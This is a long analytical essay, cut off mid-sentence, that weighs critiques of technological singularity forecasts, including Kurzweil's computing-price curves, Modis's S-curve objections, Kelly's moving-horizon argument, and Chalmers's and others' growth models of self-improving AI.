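# Scientific and commercial criticisms of technological singularity advocacy, and the replies

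## What singularity advocates claim and who disputes it

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history caused by advances in technology, above all in artificial intelligence (AI). Advocates argue that the break will come within decades or has already begun. Some look forward to it, while others dread it. Critics reply that the predictions rest on weak science, that the predicted dates get pushed back, and that many advocates have a commercial interest in the idea.

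The debate is confused partly because speakers switch between three meanings of "singularity". The word can mean an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve themselves in a runaway series, a point past which nobody can predict events, or the merger of people with machines.

### Good's explosion, Vinge's horizon, Kurzweil's merger

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a statistician at Trinity College, Oxford. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people could, the better machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". He called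 the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

Good's argument depends mostly on a premise he hardly defends, that the improvements keep coming. Each new design might be harder to find than the last, and the difficulty might grow faster than the machine's ability. Good did give a reason to think that progress would not naturally stop at human level. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellect, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. That is a guess about costs, and he made no apology for speculating. Later writers have divided his idea into versions by how much of the work AI must speed up. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software from one that also needs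 better chip technology, and from one that needs faster chip production as well.

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction novelist who taught mathematics and computing at San Diego State University, focused less on the machine than on whether people could predict what would come after it. His own bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first printed use of the idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the event "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules" and compared it to the rise of the human race among the animals. He said that he chose the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point", in a remark that Elon University reproduces from the writer Kevin Kelly.

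Vinge listed four routes to a greater-than-human mind, any of which could bring about the singularity: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and improvements to human biology. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on text and speech recognition and now holds a post at Google, is the best-known advocate of merging humans with AI. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he describes nanotechnology that connects the brain to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, so that people join with AI and gain millions of times their natural computing power. "This event is what I mean by the Singularity," he writes. But in the questions and answers that accompanied *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he called the merger "just the precursor".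 The singularity would come later, when machines had redesigned themselves so quickly that unenhanced people could no longer follow technical progress. This earlier account combines Good's mechanism with some of Vinge's horizon. The difference between Kurzweil's two accounts may be one of emphasis, but critics of "Kurzweil's singularity" still need to specify which one they are criticizing.

Kurzweil's two main predictions are that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that the singularity will arrive around 2045. He published both dates in his 2005 book and restated them in 2024. In 2005 he expected human-level AI to come through reverse-engineering the brain, and MIT Libraries (2011), in a notice of the book, gave 2029 as his date for doing so. He also ties his hopes for a much longer life to 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter on his claims, quotes him telling an audience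 in 2024 that by 2029 a diligent person will get back a full year of life expectancy for each year that passes.

The choice of 2045 is harder to explain than that of 2029. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that nothing in particular happens at a billion. The number might mark the latest point by which something disruptive should have happened, but the events Kurzweil predicts for the early 2030s already look disruptive enough to count. He estimates that a thousand dollars of computing would outdo a human brain about a thousandfold by 2030. The objection weakens the claim that the trend points to the mid-2040s for large changes, but it leaves open whether such changes are coming.

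### Accepting one meaning and rejecting another

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has spent his career on the risks of an intelligence explosion, finds the mixing of these ideas "very annoying". Yudkowsky (2007) sorted singularity talk into three schools. Two of them match Good's explosion and Vinge's horizon. The third, "accelerating change", holds that technology speeds up along curves smooth enough to date future inventions, and he listed Kurzweil there. He argued that the schools support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the long-running trend in the shrinking of transistors, to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Vinge's horizon would make that forecast impossible, because nobody can guess what a superior mind will do. Good's explosion would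 make the forecast too low, because machine researchers would make faster progress than the human researchers who set the trend.

Yudkowsky takes the intelligence explosion seriously, but he told the science journalist John Horgan that merging humans with machines is an unlikely source of the first superhuman intelligence. The interview appeared in *Scientific American* as *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He compared merger to putting a robotic exoskeleton on a horse, which no one could even begin to do until a century after the first cars, and which would still leave the horse slower than a car. He also denied that Moore's law can predict the arrival of AI, which he regards as a software problem. If surgeons never manage more than a slow connection to the brain, merger fails but Good's argument is unaffected, since a machine that designs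 machines doesn't need one.

A criticism can also rule out Good's intelligence explosion without ruling out Vinge's horizon. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) consider the view, which they associate with the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn, that intelligence arises only from biological evolution. If this is true, no machine is intelligent, so no machine can start the series of redesigns that Good described. But the view does not rule out improving people's brains, either by changing their biology or by attaching devices that help living tissue to think. Vinge's horizon would still be possible if the enhanced people became clever enough. Vinge therefore conceded more than he needed to when he wrote in 1993 that there might never be a singularity if Searle was right, since his own biological route did not need a thinking machine.

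Kurzweil's version of merger is more vulnerable to Searle's argument. Kurzweil expects the nonbiological part of human intelligence to predominate by the 2030s, but if Searle's premise is right, no such part could exist. The argument does not count against Good's intelligence explosion, because Good defined his machine by what it can do. A critic can deny that a computer truly thinks and still admit that it might do all the work of a chip designer.

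### Three kinds of growth

Kurzweil predicts when the singularity will happen using what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. His critics often accept his data but dispute the shape of the curve he fits to it.

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period. A quantity that doubles every year grows to about a thousand times its starting value after ten years and about a million times after twenty, but it never becomes infinite.

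In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years, and the formula reaches infinity at the end of year twenty. No physical quantity can become infinite, so the formula must stop describing the world before then. This is the only curve in the dispute with a singularity in the mathematical sense, a point at which a function has no defined value. Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor and that rates of change will not become infinite.

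An S-curve looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, it might run 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84, 91. Doubling would give 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64. With a little measurement error, the first four readings are not enough to tell the two series apart.

Both sides face that difficulty. Theodore Modis, a specialist in fitting S-curves and Kurzweil's most persistent opponent on this point, argues that anything subject to competition meets a natural limit. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at around 72 percent. Fisher and Severini put current American use at about 92 percent and still rising. Modis had presented the forecast as notional, but it shows how much an S-curve depends on a ceiling that the early data do not reveal.

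In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge suggested that progress could also disappoint if the usefulness of software grew only with the logarithm of hardware power. A millionfold gain in hardware would then add only twice as much usefulness as a thousandfold gain. Computers could keep improving exponentially while the things people do with them improved slowly.

### The people in the dispute

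In 2009 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of XPRIZE, announced Singularity University, a private institute that teaches executives about exponential technologies. Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025 that the self-described singularity movement had gone out of fashion, but by July 2026 two heads of AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, were saying that the singularity had arrived. Some executives avoid the label but hold much the same beliefs. Fisher and Severini count Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, among them, and his praise appears on the jacket of Kurzweil's 2024 book.

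The academic critics include Modis, the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Among science journalists, Horgan has called the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from war and climate change, and others compare it to a religion. Yudkowsky replied to Horgan that nobody can learn what a self-improving program would do by psychoanalysing the people who worry about it. He argued that either each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates sharply, or the gains shrink and progress stalls, and that the outcome depends on the algorithms.

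Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom are among the researchers who take rapid AI progress seriously but reject Kurzweil's way of forecasting it, so they don't fit neatly with either the believers or the doubters. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts.

Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics", and split each camp by how much uncertainty its members admit. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, hold that the transformation is inevitable. Weak ones, such as Bostrom, call it likely, provided current trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible. Weak skeptics, such as Modis, are willing to forecast the distant future but disagree with transformationalists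 about the rate of growth or the model. Boden, a strong skeptic, thinks forecasts that far ahead are not worth making. Acemoglu leans the same way, and limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

Some of the fiercest opponents hold similar views. Modis's early research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book, and Kurzweil says that the two of them differ only over how long the S-curves will take to level off. Bostrom and Boden both refuse to use Kurzweil's curves to predict a date, though Bostrom expects human-level machines by mid-century. Yudkowsky is hard to classify because he agrees with the strong skeptics that no graph can show when the decisive threshold will be reached, but also points out that not knowing the date is no reason to think it is far off.

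Fisher and Severini also argue that scientific proof cannot settle the underlying disagreements, which are about whether intelligence must be biological, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and what shape progress takes. That seems right for the first but too strong for the other two. In 2029, for example, people can check Kurzweil's prediction for that year if they agree on a test.

Some evidence on these claims is already available. Historical trend curves bear on Kurzweil's dates, and mathematical models on whether Good's intelligence explosion would keep accelerating or slow down and stop. Past predictions can be checked against what happened, and experts have answered surveys about when human-level AI will arrive. Brain research and laboratory work on brain-computer interfaces bear mostly on the claim that humans will merge with machines, and measurements of current AI systems on the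 claim that the singularity has already begun. Business records bear on the charge of hype, and the two sides' published exchanges show how often each has answered what the other wrote.

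## Historical trend curves and the law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil gets his dates by plotting how much computing a fixed sum of money bought at different times, extending the line, and finding when it will cross his estimate of the human brain's computing power. He describes the singularity both as a merger of people with machines and as the arrival of machines too fast for anyone to follow. Both accounts depend on this trend, because neither event will happen on his schedule unless computing becomes enormously cheaper than it was when he wrote.

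### How Kurzweil builds the curve

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) measures computing progress in calculations per second per thousand dollars, adjusted for inflation. He considers Moore's law too narrow because it counts only transistors on a chip, and engineers also speed up computers in other ways, such as using memory better. He plots 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale. Each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line.

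The machines span five technologies: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. In Kurzweil's account, each technology follows its own S-curve. When one curve flattens, engineers turn to another technology that continues the growth, so the successive S-curves together form one long exponential. Moore's law describes only the fifth technology. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the growth.

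Kurzweil then extends the curve to estimate when computers will match the brain. He credits the brain with 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection, or 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in all. On his curve, a thousand dollars buys that much computing around 2023, and as much as all human brains together around 2049. One strength of the method is that, as long as the doubling continues, even a large error in the brain estimate changes the dates little. If computing power doubles every year, an error of a factor of 100 moves each date by less than seven years.

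Kurzweil also claims that the growth rate itself rises. The plot of his 49 machines curves upwards even on a logarithmic scale. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He calls this "double" exponential growth. In a forecast from 2001 to 2045, doubling every two years multiplies computing power by about four million, while doubling every year multiplies it by about eighteen trillion.

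He offers a small mathematical model to explain the pattern. Computing power, V, is proportional to W, the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Knowledge in turn accumulates at a rate proportional to V, because engineers use computers to design computers. So W grows at a rate proportional to its own size, which is exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds N, the spending on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially too. Knowledge now grows at a rate proportional to N times W, its percentage growth rate climbs along with N, and the result is a double exponential:

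V = a · exp(b · e^(kt))

where t is time and a, b and k are constants. (The formula that Kurzweil prints is slightly different. It simplifies to an exponent in t squared, which means a growth rate that rises in a straight line. His assumptions do lead to the faster curve, so the slip does him no harm.) Even this curve never reaches infinity at a finite date.

The model explains the trend only if its assumptions hold, and those assumptions already imply exponential growth. Computing power might instead rise with the square root of knowledge, so that each addition to knowledge helps less than the one before. With constant spending, computing power would then grow linearly, even though engineers would still be using each generation of computers to design the next. Feedback alone doesn't guarantee acceleration, so the argument depends mainly on the data.

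### Modis and the search for a ceiling

Theodore Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the beginning of an S-curve for an exponential. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, appeals to what he calls the law of natural growth: the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth that remains. For a quantity X with a ceiling M and an initial growth rate r,

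dX/dt = rX(1 − X/M)

While X is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As X approaches M, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops. Biologists use the equation to model rabbits in a fenced field, and others have applied it to epidemics and new products. A contributor to the collection *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* made the same point more generally: "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term".

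Take a quantity that starts at 1 with a growth rate of 1. The table compares unlimited growth with growth towards two different ceilings.

| Time | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 403 | 288 | 388 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 957 | about 6,900 |

By time 3 the quantity has grown twentyfold, but the three figures are still within 2 percent of one another. A good fit to data from that stage cannot establish whether growth will continue or where it will stop.

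Kurzweil had written that many trends were approaching the "knee" of the curve, where growth begins to look explosive. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) objects that an exponential has no knee, since anyone can move it by redrawing the vertical scale. He then uses the word more loosely, for the point at which people first notice an explosion, and looks for that point in world population, American oil production and Moore's law. He finds it between 3 and 28 percent of the ceiling, the level at which growth stops, and concludes that a trend at its knee has less than a hundredfold growth left. Kurzweil's graph has supercomputers reaching 6 × 10^23 operations per second in 2045. By Modis's rule they could never pass 10^25, whereas Kurzweil expects them eventually to pass 10^50.

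This is much weaker than the general point about S-curves. Modis has no better way of locating the knee than Kurzweil. He took his ceiling for Moore's law from other people's forecasts of physical limits, so it can hardly confirm a rule for forecasting limits. In the 2012 chapter he calculates that an S-curve departs from its exponential by 15 percent when it has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, so it can still grow about sevenfold. The calculation is correct, but it applies only to a trend that has visibly begun to bend. A trend that is still straight on a logarithmic plot could grow by any amount before reaching its ceiling.

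Modis's own figures for world population show how unstable the ceilings are. When he fits an S-curve to the twentieth century, population levels off at around 9 billion. When he fits one to the whole period since the time of Christ, it levels off at 1.75 trillion, by the year 2700. He puts the uncertainty on the larger figure at up to 75 percent either way, but even the low end is dozens of times the smaller figure. He admits that a forecast for 2700 is closer to fiction than to science, but the choice of starting date still changed the ceiling nearly two hundredfold.

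Modis has a better argument about the handover from one technology to the next. Kurzweil grants that every technology saturates, but argues that the next one keeps growth going. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves can form a larger S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, and although each burst might have looked like a fresh start, the total still levelled off.

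Kurzweil replies that innovation doesn't run out the way food runs out for rabbits, because each stage supplies better tools for the next, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep creating new options. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit on computing, but doesn't expect anyone to come near it this century. Fisher and Severini treat the endless succession of technologies as an assumption about history, which seems fair. In 2001, Kurzweil could point to four handovers from one technology to the next, which is encouraging but doesn't show that a suitable replacement will always be ready.

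Henry Adams's earlier law of acceleration is a useful warning. Fisher and Severini describe how Adams, an American historian, began in 1904 with the rate at which coal extraction doubled, then extended the pattern to technology as a whole and later to thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### Which points, and which curve

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, asked whether Kurzweil was picking points that fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil replied that the trends become clearer as he adds more points, and asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculating device of 1901 offered better value than the computers of 2001. None did, but this shows only that computing became cheaper, which is clear even without a careful choice of machines. The claim that it became cheaper at an ever-increasing rate is much less secure, because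 it depends heavily on a few old machines and on the type of curve drawn through them.

An invented example shows how extending a fitted curve can mislead. Suppose one computing technology doubles in value for money every six years for forty years, and a different one then doubles every two years for the next twenty. On a logarithmic chart, this makes two straight lines that meet at a corner. A parabola through the beginning, the corner and the end passes close to all the data and bends upwards. If the newer technology keeps its pace for another forty years, computing improves a millionfold, but the parabola predicts a ten-billionfold improvement. The extra factor of ten thousand comes entirely from the slow early machines, since the recent data show no acceleration. The early machines lie well above the newer technology's line extended backwards, so the parabola has to bend upwards to fit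 both, and it keeps bending after the data stop.

Modis makes the related complaint that Kurzweil finds double exponentials only when he divides performance by price. Performance rises along one S-curve and price falls along another, and their ratio can grow faster or slower than an exponential depending on the two curves. Modis thinks Kurzweil should estimate the curves separately before taking the ratio. He also objects to R², the correlation coefficient that Kurzweil prints beside his fits. A steep line and a nearly flat one can be perfectly correlated, because R² measures whether two series rise together but not how far apart they are.

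Kurzweil fitted an exponential to American GDP and got a correlation close to 1. Modis compared the exponential with an S-curve, using a stricter measure of error, and the error fell from 3,250 for the exponential to 1,112 for the S-curve. Some improvement was certain, since an S-curve has an extra adjustable parameter and approaches an exponential as its ceiling rises. But a fall of about two thirds is large enough to suggest that growth had slowed, though it is harder to say whether it had slowed towards a fixed ceiling.

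The evidence is worse for historical milestones than for machines. Kurzweil's 2005 book opens with charts of major turning points since the Big Bang, which seem to arrive faster and faster. Most of the data came from Modis, who is scathing about its quality. Only one of his fourteen lists, Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar, covered the whole period with dates. Another came without dates, so Modis supplied them, and a third consisted of his own guesses. Kurzweil then counted an average of thirteen of the lists as an additional list and claimed fifteen independent sources.

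Modis nevertheless used the milestones to make his own forecast. If the change that each milestone brings keeps growing exponentially, the gaps between milestones keep shrinking by roughly half and add up to a finite span of time. New milestones would have come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then every six days during 2022, with infinite change less than a year later. Under his S-curve, the next two come in 2033 and 2078. The exponential forecast has plainly failed, but that is little evidence for the S-curve, which nobody can check before 2033. Modis also raises the possibility that milestones might seem to crowd towards the present in any century, because people remember recent events better than distant ones. Someone had told him, for example, that he should have included Facebook. Such a bias would invalidate both forecasts.

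Other lists of inventions give the opposite result. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the Pentagon's Naval Air Warfare Center, analyzed 7,200 innovations from a history of science and technology and found that the rate of innovation relative to world population peaked in 1873 (*A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, 2005). He estimated that technology had already reached 85 percent of its economic limit, and projected 90 percent for 2018 and 95 percent for 2038. His other measure, American patents per head, peaked in 1915 according to The Kurzweil Library's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005). Horgan, who writes in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* that Huebner "sounds as kooky as Kurzweil", gives the year as 1916.

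The decline Huebner reports depends on dividing the number of innovations by population. The world had about 1.2 billion people in 1850 and 6 billion by 1999, so innovations per head could fall by almost four fifths while the number of innovations each year kept rising. The yearly number seems more relevant to how fast technology changes. The patent series also doesn't decline steadily. Reason (2005) reports that it fell by half between 1915 and 1985, then rose to 75 percent of its peak by 1999.

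That recovery may be a poor measure of invention. The World Economic Forum's *What's next for the future of American innovation?* (2018) points out that a modern invention often needs dozens or even hundreds of patents. Researchers who count innovations have to correct for this, and the correction can determine the result. *Inventive processes in nature* charts innovations per billion people using a list of historic inventions for all but the last two points. Those two come from patent data, on the assumption that 2 percent of patent applications are put to any real use. If the true share were 4 percent, both points would double.

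A narrower version of Huebner's worry is better supported. Kenny (2023) writes in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking* that innovation per researcher appears to be falling, as researchers grow older and need more time and more collaborators to reach the frontier of their fields. This challenges the central claim of the law of accelerating returns, that better tools make the next advance easier. Total output can still grow exponentially if the number of researchers grows fast enough, but Kenny expects fewer potential innovators in future.

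### Kelly's moving mirage

Kevin Kelly's objection does not depend on flaws in Kurzweil's data. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which Kelly wrote in 2006 and reposted twenty years later, he argues that no point on an exponential curve differs from any other. The most recent stretch always looks nearly vertical on an ordinary graph, but when the graph is redrawn ten years later, that stretch looks flat and the new right-hand edge looks steep. Kelly says Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same graph in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. Kelly also reproduces the journalist Kevin Drum's extension of Kurzweil's milestone chart. The original stopped about thirty years short of the present, and when Drum continued the line, it placed the singularity in the present.

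Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answers that he never meant the singularity to be a point of infinite growth. He compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, where density is still finite but an outsider can hardly see what lies beyond. He calls Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because the chart uses logarithmic scales on both axes, including time. He argues that a forecaster may extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear, and even then must check that the technologies to support it will be available and "will not saturate". He says the milestone charts show only that acceleration has taken place.

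Kurzweil agrees with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth, but says it becomes explosive when it reaches a level that matters. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists were interested. A decade later, growth from 10 million to 80 million looked identical on a logarithmic chart but changed the world.

Kurzweil is right about the chart, and I think Kelly's argument fails in general, because a smooth trend can still lead to an abrupt change, as when water warms steadily and then boils.

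But nobody could find the boiling point by studying the shape of the temperature curve, and the shape of the computing curve likewise can't give the date of the singularity. That date requires separate evidence that something happens at a particular level of computing, and Kurzweil's evidence is his comparison with the brain. His rule about saturation also again raises Modis's question of whether the next technology will be ready.

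Some critics attack a faster curve than the one Kurzweil drew. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann calls the singularity story dramatic, simple and wrong. He writes that if you work exponential growth through to its logical conclusion, "there you have the singularity". Michael Bess works it through in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books. He starts from Kurzweil's claim that the twentieth century's progress would have taken twenty years at the pace of 2000. The same amount would then take fourteen years, then seven. Bess keeps halving the time until, after about 27 years, a century's worth of change takes eight hours.

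Exponential growth doesn't produce this halving. If the pace of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil's 2001 essay claims, successive blocks of that size take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and after 28 years each block still takes nearly three. Kurzweil thinks the doubling time is itself shrinking, which would shorten these intervals, but Bess's endless halving is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. Bess's physical point still holds. A nuclear chain reaction doubles many times, then uses up its fuel or blows it apart.

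### The curve in 2025, and the electricity behind it

Kurzweil published the formula for his computing curve, so readers can check it. It gives about 5 × 10^16 calculations per second per thousand dollars for 2025, and more than twice that for 2026. Later versions of his chart use Nvidia graphics processors for their latest points, so one of those makes a reasonable comparison. Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5090 in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, or somewhat over $1,000 in 2000 dollars. It performs about 10^14 standard 32-bit operations per second, according to Nvidia's specification, or about 1/500 of the formula's figure for 2025. Its least precise mode, which uses four-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips zeros, reaches about 3.4 × 10^15, or about 1/15 of that figure.

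The crude mode is probably closer to what Kurzweil had in mind, since he assumed that computers would switch to simple calculations of the kind neural networks need. On that count the card came three to four years behind his curve, and on the 32-bit count about eight. Computing has still become vastly cheaper, and a forecaster who expected the end of Moore's law to stop the trend would have done much worse than Kurzweil. But the acceleration has not appeared. Measured from the formula's value for 2000, the card represents a doubling every 15 to 20 months, slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported in 2001. One card is a rough test, and its price leaves out the rest of the computer, but including the rest would widen the gap.

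In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil dismissed electricity as a limit, writing that silicon chips use insignificant amounts of it. That was reasonable for a single chip of the time. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, equivalent to a constant 55 gigawatts, or the output of some 55 large nuclear reactors. Each calculation takes far less energy than it did in 1990, but people now run so many more that the total has grown.

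Rising consumption counts against the claim that the resources behind the growth are "relatively unbounded", though not against the law of accelerating returns itself, which concerns the price of a calculation. In Kurzweil's own model, the double exponential appears only when spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially, and that spending has to pay for factories and power stations. Suppose that spending starts at 1 percent of the economy and grows by 20 percent a year while the economy grows by 3 percent. After thirty years it would take up the entire economy, so N's growth would have to slow to the economy's rate long before then. In the model, computing would still improve exponentially if N levelled off, but the growth rate would stop rising.

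### From calculations to intelligence

Even a perfect forecast of computing power would not be enough to predict the growth of machine intelligence. CITP Blog's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* describes the singularity theory as a claim about the future growth rate of machine intelligence, but Kurzweil's graph has no axis for intelligence. In the 2001 essay, he acknowledges that hardware of human capacity is "necessary but not sufficient" and says that the software matters even more. He expected to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain, using scanners that would also improve exponentially. But a scanner's resolution measures how much detail people can see, not how soon they will understand it. Researchers have to test AI systems to find out whether cheaper computing has produced more capable AI.

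In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil estimated that reproducing the functions of every region of the human brain requires between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card sold mainly for video games, already reaches the lower figure.

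## Mathematical models of self-improving AI

Good's intelligence explosion requires a feedback loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research better still. It doesn't require a trend in the price of computing. A mathematical model of the loop can show whether runaway improvement follows from stated assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are true. Much of the argument about the models is over a few quantities that nobody has measured well.

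### Chalmers's argument

Good made his case in a few sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote it as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

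1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he commits to much less than Vinge or Kurzweil did. He also makes an exception for "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research.

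Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should manage it faster. The second premise depends on how engineers reach human-level intelligence. They can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, but biological reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, and improving the reproductive process doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same limitation, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers expects that emulated brains would still help people find a method they could improve.

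The third premise relies on Good's explosion, in which a series of redesigns leads from AI+ to AI++. Each machine must surpass its designer by at least the same margin as the one before, which requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and says that denying it is perhaps an opponent's most promising argument. He later said he was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 authors who commented on his paper for a journal had focused on it.

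The outcome depends heavily on whether the thesis holds. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers also describes a case in which the thesis fails, where a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21 percent above where it began.

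Chalmers defends the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but that it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. David Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that one case from the dawn of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, can't show that returns stay high through a long series of redesigns. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

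Chalmers can avoid the word "intelligence". His argument works for any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, as long as improving it also improves the other abilities people care about. But this doesn't fix the Turing example, since Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything. Thorstad has the stronger argument here. The thesis might still be true, but an anecdote can't establish it, and modellers have tried to replace the anecdote with a number.

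### The growth equation

The simplest model of the loop is

dA/dt = kA^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is the capability of AI, t is time, and dA/dt is the rate at which capability rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r measures how strongly present capability speeds up further gains. When A doubles, the rate of improvement is multiplied by 2^r. If r is 1, the rate also doubles, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the rate rises proportionally less than capability, so percentage growth slows. If r is above 1, percentage growth keeps rising, and capability follows a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

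Here is the equation with A starting at 1 and k equal to 1 per year.

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

Close to the threshold, the three kinds of growth are hard to tell apart for a long time. When r is 1.1, the formula reaches infinity after ten years, but capability after two years is 9.3, compared with 7.4 when r is 1 and 6.2 when r is 0.9. Anyone who measured capability with an error of about 20 percent could easily confuse neighbouring cases.

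If generations take equal time, Chalmers's proportionality thesis corresponds to an r of 1, which gives exponential growth that never reaches infinity. He gets an infinity by adding the "speed explosion", an idea the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. If machines design the computers they run on, each doubling of computing speed makes them think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. Growth is then hyperbolic, and if the first doubling takes two years, speed becomes infinite after four.

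Chalmers says that the laws of physics would stop capability from becoming infinite. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to. Modellers use a hyperbola as others use an exponential, to describe part of a process that must eventually level off. If capability rose a millionfold along a hyperbola and then stopped, the model would have succeeded over the range that matters. The objection that nothing can become infinite therefore does not address the modellers' claim, though it applies to anyone who uses the formula to predict a date for the end of history.

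### AI as the research workforce

The equation by itself gives no reason for r to have one value rather than another. Modellers find a reason in a theory of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In this version A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 41 percent. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find as people use up the easy ones. It is greater than zero, so a fixed number of researchers can't keep technology growing even exponentially. Jones attributed past steady growth to the growing number of researchers.

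Now let AI do the research. In the models that Ord discusses, A becomes the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. If C is the computing power available, the AI workforce is L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. Substituting CA for L gives

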